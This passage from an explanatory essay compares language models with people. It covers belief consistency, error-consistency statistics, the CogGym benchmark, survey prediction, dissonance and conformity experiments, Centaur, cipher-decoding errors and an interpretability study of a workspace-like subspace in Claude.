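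A stricter version of the test uses one *α* and one *β* for all the threshold, cost and betting prompts, and gives the formula the threshold that each prompt implies. The researchers fitted the formula on two of the three forms, or two of the three domains, and predicted the third. The strongest models' decisions were still highly predictable, with 60–80% of the variance explained, while predictions for weaker models were considerably less accurate. A model can pass even this version if its bias is the same in every prompt. For example, it could shift every threshold up by one unit of log odds, and so require a probability of about 58% where 33.3% would be enough.

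The results cover only yes-or-no unknowns and single decisions, so they don't show whether a belief also predicts what a model does over a long project. A simple program could also pass. A web page that calculates kidney risk from a patient's age and health, and compares it with whatever threshold the user enters, would give perfectly predictable answers, but few people would say that it believes anything. The strong models are more impressive because the same method works across three unrelated subjects and ordinary English prompts, but they may differ from the web page only in breadth. Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful way to predict these models, and acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

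### Who holds the belief

A contradiction counts against a believer only if the same believer gave both answers. Smolin and Wilder note that philosophers, including David Chalmers and Pierre Beckmann with Patrick Butlin, have distinguished several candidates for the believer: the weights, an instance and a persona. If one instance says that a patient probably has kidney disease and another says the opposite, and the believer is the weights, they resemble one person who wavers. If each instance is a separate believer, the two resemble doctors who disagree, and neither has contradicted itself.

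To see how much instances differ, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The typical gap between answers that followed different pieces of reasoning was therefore about 1.4 times the gap between answers that followed the same one, since √[1/(1 − 0.5)] ≈ 1.4. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well.

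Neither human comparison fits completely. Like two doctors, the instances had no access to one another's reasoning, but they shared everything the model had learned in training, and no two doctors have learned all the same things. Unlike the instances, a person who wavers can remember yesterday's opinion and try to reconcile it with today's.

Goldstein thinks the instance is the better candidate. Within one conversation, a model that has said 30% for A and 40% for B can use both figures to answer 70% for "A or B", so his argument no longer guarantees a contradiction. He compares this to a person who sticks to earlier choices even when they now prefer something else. But an instance isn't perfectly consistent either. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a model answered the same question repeatedly with its previous answers in view. Its probabilities drifted during the early repetitions, although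 they should on average have stayed the same because the previous answers contained no new evidence.

### What to do with the score

What a contradiction does to a test score depends on its kind and on the claim that the score is meant to support:

- Wording: report the average score across equivalent versions and the range. If two models change places when the wording changes, the test can't rank them.
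- A user's challenge: keep the score for first answers as evidence of ability, and report accuracy after an objection separately. The second figure matters more for a tutor or an adviser.
- Persona: attach the score to the persona and publish the prompt that created it. An average over several personas describes none of them.
- Language: ask native speakers whether the key words match. If they do, report a score for each language and don't assume that a good result in English holds elsewhere.
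- Stated probability and action: don't use accurate forecasts as evidence of good decisions. Test the decisions themselves, with the stakes spelled out.
- An unstated choice: repeat the test with a private notepad. If the contradictions stop, the model lacked a place to keep its choice, and the original score says little about its ability to plan or bluff.
- One utterance: mark the answer wrong even if half of it is right, because a user can't tell which half to trust.
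- Separate instances: report the spread between runs as well as the average. People who will see only one run also need to know the share of questions that the model gets right every time.

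## Comparing patterns of answers and errors

Two students can both score 80% on a maths exam even if one misses every question about fractions and the other makes slips throughout, so they may need different lessons despite their equal marks. People and language models with equal scores can differ in the same way, so researchers also compare their answers to each item.

Such comparisons often fail to distinguish between answering accurately, answering as people do, and predicting how people will answer. A well-known puzzle, the *Linda problem*, shows the difference. People read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank clerk or a feminist bank clerk. Many choose the feminist bank clerk, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank clerk is also a bank clerk. An accurate model answers "bank clerk", while a model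 that answers as people do often makes the mistake. A model that is good at predicting people's answers predicts that many of them will make the mistake, whatever its own answer would be.

### Errors on the same items

Two respondents who are usually right will agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured *error consistency*, which is agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They used a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It counts two respondents as agreeing on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong:

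κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each answer 90 of 100 items correctly. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree on about 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, then κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 ≈ 0.44. They both get the same five items wrong, compared with the one item expected by chance.

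With so few errors, κ is imprecise. In this example, each additional shared error raises it by 0.11. κ also depends on how closely the two respondents' accuracies match. If the person scores 90% and the model 60%, κ can't exceed 0.29, even when the model fails every item that the person fails. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ is always zero if exactly one respondent answers every item correctly, and undefined if both do. The measure therefore becomes less useful as models approach full marks.

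Geirhos and colleagues argue that systems with the same strategy should fail on the same items, so a κ of zero shows that their strategies differ. This holds only if the errors are systematic. If all the errors are random slips, even two runs of the same model will have a κ near zero. Interpreting the agreement between a person and a model also requires knowing how well people agree with each other.

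The measure comes from research on image recognition, where Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen networks. On line drawings, κ between people and networks was close to zero, while the networks agreed with one another even more than people did. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer vision models. For comparison, the average κ between two people in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) was only 0.49, and individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The studies used different images, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a model with a κ of 0.45 may be about as similar to a person as another person is.

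### Typical human mistakes

Kappa does not account for which wrong answers were given. If a person and a model fail the same item, they count as agreeing even if they chose different wrong options for unrelated reasons.

*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on twelve tasks that psychologists had designed to expose biases in human reasoning. One of the tasks was the Linda problem. Each model answered each task ten times. The researchers recorded whether each answer was correct and whether it was "human-like". They counted a wrong answer as human-like if it showed the bias the task is known for.

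Most of the wrong answers were not human-like. GPT-4 gave 23 wrong answers out of 120, and five of those were human-like. Claude 2 had the highest proportion of human-like errors, with 15 out of 41 wrong answers. Other mistakes included wrong calculations and faulty logic, and sometimes a model reasoned correctly but then gave a different answer. Google's Bard, for example, worked out that two letters needed turning over but then named only one.

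The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many of people's mistakes would fall outside the expected bias. The label "human-like" is also confusing, because it covers correct answers with sound reasoning. GPT-4 was the most human-like model, at 73%, almost entirely because it was usually right. Yet psychologists use these tasks because people often get them wrong, so a model that is right most of the time may resemble people less.

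Three tasks that also had an easier version gave better evidence of a difference between people and the models. People do better on the easier versions, but the models generally did better on only one of them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic versions were already in the models' training data. All seven models are now obsolete, and less famous experiments give better evidence about newer ones.

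### CogGym

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison described here. It includes 258 experiments from 100 published papers, collected with the help of more than 30 research labs. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about things like falling objects, other people's goals, and who is to blame for an accident. Many of the questions have no right answer, so the study measured how closely models' answers matched people's instead of how often they were right.

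They converted every experiment into a standard format, which software turned into a web page for people and a prompt for models. The two versions had closely matched instructions, materials and answer options. An AI system drafted each conversion, and a researcher compared it with the original. The prompt told the model that it was a participant in a cognitive science experiment. Fifty models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, answered every question ten times, except that some models skipped questions with images or videos they could not process.

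For each experiment, Wu and colleagues averaged people's answers and the model's answers to each item, then calculated the squared correlation (R²) between the two sets of averages. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the share of people and the share of runs that chose each option. An R² of 1 means that the model's averages rise and fall exactly in line with people's, even if the answers themselves differ. For example, a model that assigns 20 points more blame than people in every case also gets an R² of 1.

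Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average on all three kinds of material:

| Material | Random answers | Best model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people better. Among models with open weights, newer models did not fit people's answers to text or images significantly better than older ones of the same size. Centaur, a model trained on people's answers in experiments, scored only 0.42 on text (discussed in the next section). These results are averages, and the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another, sometimes within a single paper.

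One of the largest mismatches between people and models involved a computer program that produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only two of eleven people thought 41 was a likely next number. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said it was in every run, because all the numbers are odd. The researchers chose this example because the mismatch was so large, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a model can give a sensible answer that few people would give.

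### Split-half reliability as a ceiling

The human references in the table come from *split-half reliability*. Wu and colleagues randomly divided the participants into two halves, averaged each half's answers to every item, and correlated the two sets of averages, repeating this 100 times for each experiment. If the halves disagree about which of two drivers deserves more blame, the difference comes from who happened to be in each half, and a model can't be expected to match it.

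Each half has only half as many people as the full sample, so its averages contain more noise. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

*r* for the full sample = 2*r* / (1 + *r*),

where *r* on the right is the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlate at 0.93, the corrected value is 1.86/1.93 ≈ 0.96. Its square is 0.93, the reference for text.

This is how well a second group of people, of the same size and from the same population, should match the first. It is a better target than 1, which would require a model to resemble the participants more closely than other people do. A model that gave the exact average of the whole population could exceed this target, with an R² of up to 0.96 in this example, because its answers would have no sampling noise. Wu and colleagues therefore rightly call their reference conservative.

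The researchers could calculate the human references for only about two thirds of the experiments, because the others had too few individual answers. On roughly the same experiments as the references, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.59 on text and 0.53 on images, close to its overall results, but only 0.23 on video. That is hard to reconcile with its overall video score of 0.43. If all 85 eligible video experiments counted towards that score, the 23 outside this group would have to average about 0.97, higher than the human reference. Missing results may explain part of the discrepancy, but the gap on video is probably larger than it appears in the table.

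### Other explanations for the gap

A low fit could come from poor human data or from mistakes in converting the experiments. To check, Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new participants for 15 randomly chosen experiments through Prolific, a website for online studies. The new participants' averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the conversions had badly distorted the experiments, the new participants should have disagreed with the original ones too.

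The 0.84 is arguably a more realistic target than the split-half references, because it includes differences between studies. The gap also varied across experiments. In three of them, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new participants did, including one with videos, where it scored 0.90 and they scored 0.81. In two other video experiments, Gemini scored 0.21 and 0.15, while the new participants scored 0.92 and 0.82.

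Contamination could have made the models look more human than they are, since some may have learned the published results in training. The researchers showed models the materials from 175 experiments, without names or human data, and asked for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 exactly (17%), and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. The closeness of Gemini's guesses to the right titles correlated only weakly with how well it matched people (0.11), and the correlation could be due to chance. However, a model might have learned from an experiment's data without being able to recall the paper's title. Contamination should raise the fit, so it can't explain why the fit is low.

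The limited data on accuracy don't suggest that models differ from people because they reason better. In the 11 of 258 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini also matched people more closely in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them (a correlation of 0.72). If better reasoning explained the differences, Gemini would have matched people less closely in those experiments. But 11 experiments are too few to settle the matter for the rest, most of which have no agreed standard for what counts as better.

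### The narrow spread of repeated answers

A model can match people's average answer without answering the way people do. If half of the participants give a driver 0 points of blame and half give 100, a model that always answers 50 matches the average but none of the participants' answers.

Repeated answers from a model usually vary much less than answers from different people. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) described this in GPT-3.5, and CogGym found it in newer models. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%.

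One person who answered the same questions ten times might also vary little, so the narrow range of a model's answers matters mainly when a researcher treats repeated runs as a sample of the population. A hundred runs of Claude Opus would then suggest that the public agrees about almost everything.

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how a group of people's answers would be distributed, instead of giving their own answers. They measured how far each model's answers and estimates were from the human distribution, where 0 is a perfect match. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on text, the median distance was 0.29 for its own ten answers and 0.11 for its estimate. Two halves of the human sample differed by about 0.05 on average. Gemini apparently has information about how people disagree that its own answers don't reflect, so its ability to predict people's answers needs a separate test.

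### Predicting how people will answer

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested this ability on 70 survey experiments in the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects, such as how much a message changed people's support for a policy. They gave GPT-4 the message, the survey question and a profile of an imaginary participant, including age, education and political party, and GPT-4 estimated how that person would answer. The predicted effect of a message was the difference between the average simulated answers with and without it.

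The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for slightly different numbers of effects and participants. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those for experts' forecasts.

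However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the actual ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. This error doesn't lower the correlation. If three messages change people's opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. But detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants, so a researcher who relied on the predicted sizes would recruit far too few. People who forecast experiments also overestimate effects, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*. Bickley reports that combining their forecasts with the model's worked better than using either alone.

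A newer and stronger model did much worse at predicting opinions themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 simulated American survey participants. Across nearly 300 questions, its results differed from real survey results by an average of 12 percentage points. It estimated that 62% of Americans want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, close to the actual 60%. But none of its simulated participants wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, compared with 11% of real people.

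The two results are compatible because an experiment measures a difference. If a model makes imaginary participants ten points too favourable to a policy whichever message they read, the error cancels out when the researcher compares the messages. A survey has no such comparison, so the whole error remains.

Accuracy can make a model worse at predicting people's answers. Of Claude's simulated participants, 98% knew which right the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52% of real people. Real people were also about four times as likely to answer "not sure" when they had that option.

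Individuals are harder to predict than averages, and chance agreement matters here too. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3% of the time. On the simpler question of whether a person would like or dislike a post, the best models did only slightly better than chance.

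Prediction errors don't necessarily average out. When Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the conclusions of field experiments, their system was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%.

### What each kind of agreement supports

Equal accuracy supports the items claim, which is that the model answered a certain number of questions correctly. Error patterns add nothing to that claim, but they matter for the prediction claim. If a model fails mostly where people fail, a tester can use experience with people to guess which other questions the model will get right.

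CogGym can provide some support for the construct claim. When a model's ratings of blame rise and fall with people's across many accidents, this is evidence that the questions measure something similar in both. The R² of 0.59 averages over experiments with very good and very poor fits, so such evidence applies to particular experiments and not to "human-like reasoning" in general. A model that solves the Linda problem every time is less like people, but this is no reason to doubt its grasp of probability.

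Successful forecasts, like those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, support a different claim about prediction, that the model can help rank messages in future surveys of the same kind. They provide little evidence about the model's own traits. GPT-4 can predict which message will persuade people without being open to persuasion itself, just as a pollster can predict that older voters will oppose a tax without opposing it.

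None of these kinds of agreement establishes the process claim. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different methods. Their outputs are always identical, so no one could tell them apart by comparing their answers.

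## Judging whether similar behaviour has a similar cause

Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list, but timing them can reveal which one is running. A simple version of Quicksort becomes very slow if the list is already in order, while Mergesort doesn't. Evidence about how a system works often comes from cases like this, where two methods that normally behave alike should differ. Such cases are harder to find for people and language models, because nobody fully understands how either works.

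### Four conditions for an informative analogy

When a model behaves like a person, the cause may be similar too. The analogy is useful if it helps us learn something about the model that we couldn't learn from its behaviour alone. This is more likely if people and the model face the same problem under comparable limits, if the analogy predicts something that rival accounts don't, if researchers can rule out imitation of human text, and if changing the proposed mechanism changes the behaviour as predicted.

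Sharks and dolphins are only distantly related, but they have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water. A shared problem gives us some reason to expect similar solutions, but less if the constraints differ. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that brains prioritise resolving uncertainty because they have to decide whether to fight, flee or cooperate. GPT models don't have to make these decisions, so they may respond differently to an unclear social situation even if they can work out what the people in it are thinking.

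How much a result supports the analogy depends on what rival accounts predict:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the causes are alike / chance of the result on the rival account).

If both accounts make a result likely, say 95% under the first and 90% under the second, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only about 1.06. If the chances are 60% and 10%, observing the result multiplies those odds by six.

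When a language model responds to a test as people do, imitation is an especially serious alternative explanation to a shared cause, because the model's training text describes famous experiments and their results. Most people who show the same effects have never heard of those experiments.

Even if a study meets these conditions, several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Researchers can narrow them down by changing a proposed mechanism directly, which is often easier in a model than in a brain.

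### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

People who argue for a position they reject often agree with it more afterwards. The shift is larger if they believe they chose to argue for it, and may not happen at all if someone ordered them to. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance explains this by the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. Changing the belief relieves the discomfort, but people who were following orders feel less discomfort because they have an excuse.

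In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. After each essay, they told the model to ignore it and rate Putin on four seven-point questions. Compared with its ratings after the essays about the normal distribution, GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after writing in favour of him and less favourably after writing against him.

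This is weak evidence of dissonance, because favourable text in the context could make a favourable rating more likely without any conflict between belief and action. A second experiment with 900 runs therefore varied the instructions. In half of the runs, the researchers ordered a particular essay. In the other half, they told the model that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean:

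| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Lehr and colleagues had predicted that offering a choice would make no difference to a machine. Instead, it increased the shift by just under 0.3 standard deviations in each direction, measured from the control essays. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 political essays, and found that differences in quality or in positivity towards Putin did not explain the result. They concluded that GPT-4o had developed an analogue of a human sense of self.

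Most of the effect doesn't fit this conclusion. The gap between the two kinds of essay was 2.32 when the model had a choice and 1.76 when it didn't, so about three quarters of the gap was present without a choice. Dissonance theory predicts little change in people who have no choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that the surrounding text may have had an effect of its own.

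They also call the effects enormous by human standards, with a gap of more than four standard deviations when the model had a choice. But those standard deviations are across runs of one model, which usually vary less than answers from different people. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* gives differences of 1.5 and 2 points for two of the questions. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these differences would be 1 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is still large but much less strange.

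In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first experiment, but either had the model write the essay or supplied one in the user's message. The ratings shifted in both cases, even when the whole exchange was in a single text. A model therefore doesn't have to write the essay to be influenced by it, so discomfort about its own action isn't needed to explain the basic shift.

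Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second experiment, though, and the effect of choice was the main evidence for dissonance. They argue that this effect needs no special explanation because small changes in a prompt often have large and unexpected effects. That is plausible, but an account that allows any wording to have any effect doesn't predict that offering a choice will enlarge the shift in both directions. Their claim that every effect in a language model works through its context is more defensible, but it is also true of a humanlike effect, so it can't be used to choose between the two sides.

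In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny attributing sentience to the model and say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. A good test would vary authorship and choice together. If dissonance is the cause, offering a choice should matter much more when the model then writes the essay than when the user supplies one. If it matters equally in both cases, the effect probably comes from the words of the offer.

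### Controls for cueing and imitation

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have long dealt with this kind of dispute. In 1907, Oskar Pfungst tested whether the horse Clever Hans relied on cues from his questioners to do arithmetic. He kept the sums the same but removed the suspected cue, in some trials by using questioners who didn't know the answers and in others by blocking the horse's view of the questioner. Hans could no longer answer correctly in either case.

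For a language model, the cue may be the experiment itself. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran five classic experiments on models, naming the experiment in some prompts and presenting it as a routine task in others. One was Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which a participant judges the lengths of lines after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the actors.

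None of the three models conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When it did, the two Llama models still ignored the group, but gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, conformed in 83% of its 120 answers. In some of them, it gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it conformed in 39% of its answers.

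A researcher who mixed named and unnamed prompts in equal numbers would have found an average of about 42%, but its closeness to the human rate would have been a coincidence of the mixture. How the name affects the answers is less certain, because the prompt described a replication of the "Asch conformity experiment", and a model might take the word "conformity" as an instruction. Bose suggests testing this by giving an experiment the wrong label, but hasn't done so yet.

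Changing the content of a task is another way to test for imitation. With a prompt that named the experiment and described an agreeable character, the larger Llama model conformed in 46% of answers about lines but only 4% of answers about symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling the famous version with lines. The rates for gpt-oss-120B were 97% and 86%, so its tendency to conform was more general. However, the prompt described the character as someone who "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to conform.

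The other experiments, which Bose ran only on gpt-oss-120B, didn't follow the same pattern. People's estimates usually move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Such numbers didn't affect the model's estimates of facts it had learned, but when the quantity was invented, its estimates moved almost all the way to them, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. For an invented quantity, using the only available number may be sensible. The model also showed no tendency to continue failing projects because of money already spent. Combining these results in a single score for "human bias" would therefore be misleading.

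Lehr and colleagues used a typical instruction from dissonance experiments on people, so GPT-4o may have recognised the set-up. The Harvard Gazette reports that the effect also appeared with essays about the leaders of China and Egypt, so it isn't peculiar to Putin, but those essays used the same well-known procedure. A stronger control would use an invented politician and offer the choice in an unfamiliar way.

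Even a perfect disguise would not rule out imitation. People in novels and online arguments often defend what they have chosen, and a model could learn to do the same from them. It could also have learned to imitate people by developing a process that resembles theirs. Learning from text would then explain how the model acquired the process, rather than being an alternative explanation for its behaviour. Behaviour alone can't distinguish this from shallower copying.

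One traditional response to such uncertainty is *Morgan's canon*, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Applied to GPT-4o, the rule favours explaining its behaviour by the influence of nearby text rather than by a sense of self. But the rule is hard to apply to a system that does some difficult things easily. Recognising a 1950s experiment from its wording takes a lot of knowledge, and it isn't obviously "lower" than giving in to a group.

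Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's alternative, that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". On this view, researchers should test the simpler explanation against its rivals instead of assuming it is correct. Researchers studying dogs did this by using several independent tests of whether the animals keep track of hidden objects. An auxiliary demand or a cue can distort one test, but it is less likely to distort all of them in the same way.

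### Centaur and the limits of prediction

A model that predicts people's behaviour very well may seem to have captured how they think. The main test case is Centaur, a model presented in *Nature* in 2025. According to slides from the University of Edinburgh, its developers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, on 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological tasks.

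In a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, although the two sets of responses had similar overall statistics. This suggests that it learned something specific to people rather than only how to predict any sequence of choices. It doesn't show that Centaur produces choices as people do.

Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* describes how Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested the AI model Centaur. It could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond, far too short for a person to see something and press a key.

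These failures show why it matters whether a model has limits comparable to people's. People forget digits because their short-term memory holds only a few, but a list of 256 digits fits easily into a language model's context. Training on human choices can teach a model which mistakes people make in particular tasks without giving it the limit that causes them. A theory that included the limit would also predict forgetting in tasks nobody had tried yet.

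*Centaur: A model without a theory* goes further, arguing that the model would teach us little about human cognition even if it passed such tests, because successful prediction isn't explanation. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one. The comparison is apt for the claim that Centaur works like a mind, because studying a digital clock wouldn't teach anyone about the springs and gears in an analogue one.

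But one could use the digital clock to discover that the analogue one runs slow on cold days, and then look for the reason. Centaur's developers did something similar with a task in which people chose between options on the basis of ratings. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a strategy that people might be using, and turned it into a simple formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula didn't, and used those choices to improve the formula. The final formula predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, but a person could understand it. Any explanation of human choice is in the formula, which further experiments could refute.

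Centaur's predictions also don't carry over reliably to other experiments. In CogGym, it matched people's answers less closely than the best general models did. So a model can be trained on millions of human choices without becoming the best available predictor of people's answers. The general models are newer than the one Centaur started from, so this result doesn't show that the extra training was harmful.

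### Errors that the training predicts

Researchers can start from what a model's training rewards and work out which errors to expect, rather than starting from a human effect. McCoy and colleagues did this in *Embers of autoregression* (2023). They reasoned that because pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, the model should do better when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, even in a task where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

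Decoding a simple cipher is such a task. If each letter has been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, the decoder moves it back the same number, whatever the message is. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

A good text predictor should consider both the coded letters and how common each word is at that point in the sentence, and this can lead it to the wrong word. Suppose the letters favour the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common there. A system that combines the two kinds of evidence will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1. A careful person may also misread an unexpected word, but one who decodes the letters one at a time and checks each has no reason to do much worse on strange sentences.

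The error is better evidence about the model's method than a correct answer would be. Many methods decode ordinary sentences correctly, but few fail more as the sentences become more unusual. McCoy and colleagues also predicted this pattern from the model's training before looking for it, so it meets the condition about distinctive predictions.

In 2024, they repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was much more accurate than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was likely. Current models may show less of this effect, since they can check each letter and their post-training rewards correct answers rather than likely ones. A high average score on ciphers wouldn't show that the effect is gone, because it appears only when a tester compares likely messages with unlikely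 ones.

### When an unfamiliar method is a real ability

GPT-4's decoding was uneven, but Millière and Rathkopf's objection to mechanistic chauvinism is a reason not to conclude that it had no real ability merely because its method isn't human. They point out that if we define an ability partly by its physical basis, a system made of silicon can't have it, and no experiment could show otherwise. They prefer to compare the steps of a computation and ask how general and flexible those steps are.

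Ordinary computers are a good test of this view. They can clearly add, although they do it in binary. But in most programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to slightly more than 0.3, because neither decimal has an exact binary form. A pupil who can add large numbers wouldn't make this mistake, so a teacher wouldn't think to check for it, but programmers know to check because they understand how computers add.

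Millière and Rathkopf are therefore right that a different method can amount to a real ability, but a claim that an ability generalises is incomplete unless it specifies what the ability generalises to. Examiners usually vary the things that make a task harder for people, such as the size of the numbers or the length of the message. How well GPT-4 decoded a message depended on the likelihood of the sentence, which a human examiner would probably have held constant. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, GPT-4 had a partial ability that depended on familiar output.

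Voudouris and colleagues give a similar explanation for image-recognition networks that fail after changes too small for people to see. These networks rely mostly on superficial features such as textures. A person who recognises a cat in a thousand photographs will recognise it in a slightly altered copy, so we don't normally test people for this. Such assumptions based on human experience are safe to apply to a model only if someone has checked them on that kind of model.

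### A workspace inside Claude

The dissonance and conformity experiments changed only the model's input. Anthropic researchers have also changed the activity inside their models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory of the human brain in which many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A small part of their results enters a *global workspace*, which makes it available for speech, deliberate reasoning and many other purposes.

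A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state, and the final state determines the probabilities for the next token. The researchers measured how small changes to the state *h* at an earlier layer affect the final state at that token and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts to get a matrix *J*, and then calculated

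word scores = softmax[*W* × norm(*J* × *h*)].

Here *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn a final state into a score for each token, norm rescales the state, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest scores show which words the current state tends to make the model produce, now or later. The *J-space* is the part of the state that a few of these words, usually no more than 25, can account for. It makes up at most 10% of the variation in the state.

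Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" was not in the prompt or the answer, but the researchers used the method to find it in the middle layers. When they replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Replacements of this kind produced the predicted answer in 70% of 50 such questions.

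The method selects for words that the model might say, so changing them would be expected to affect what the model reports. It does less to ensure that those words play a role in silent reasoning. In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers used a different method to find the intermediate idea, then divided it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Replacing the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. The second figure fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the idea from re-entering the J-space.

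A workspace should make the same information available for different purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. However, only 76 of 192 such replacements worked, or 101 at double strength. Replacements worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in a different way or the method doesn't capture them well.

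The theory also predicts that routine processing can happen without the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This result comes from only eight passages, but it is probably the most informative one, because a change that simply confused the model about the language should have affected both tasks.

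Imitation is a less plausible alternative explanation here than in the dissonance experiment. Human text could teach a model to talk about its thoughts, but it contains no pattern of internal activity for the model to copy. A better explanation is that brains and models face the same problem. Any system that reasons in several steps benefits from storing a result in a form its other processes can use, so brains and models could have developed similar arrangements in different ways.

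Gurnee and colleagues also report structural similarities. The J-space acts like a workspace only in a middle band of layers, holds few concepts at once, and has unusually broad connections to the rest of the model. But the model has no clearly separate input processors like those in the theory, and information passes through its layers once for each token, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops. The researchers don't know whether concepts compete for entry in the sudden, all-or-nothing way the theory describes in people.

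The evidence supports an analogy of function more than of structure. It establishes nothing definite about experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* likewise concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

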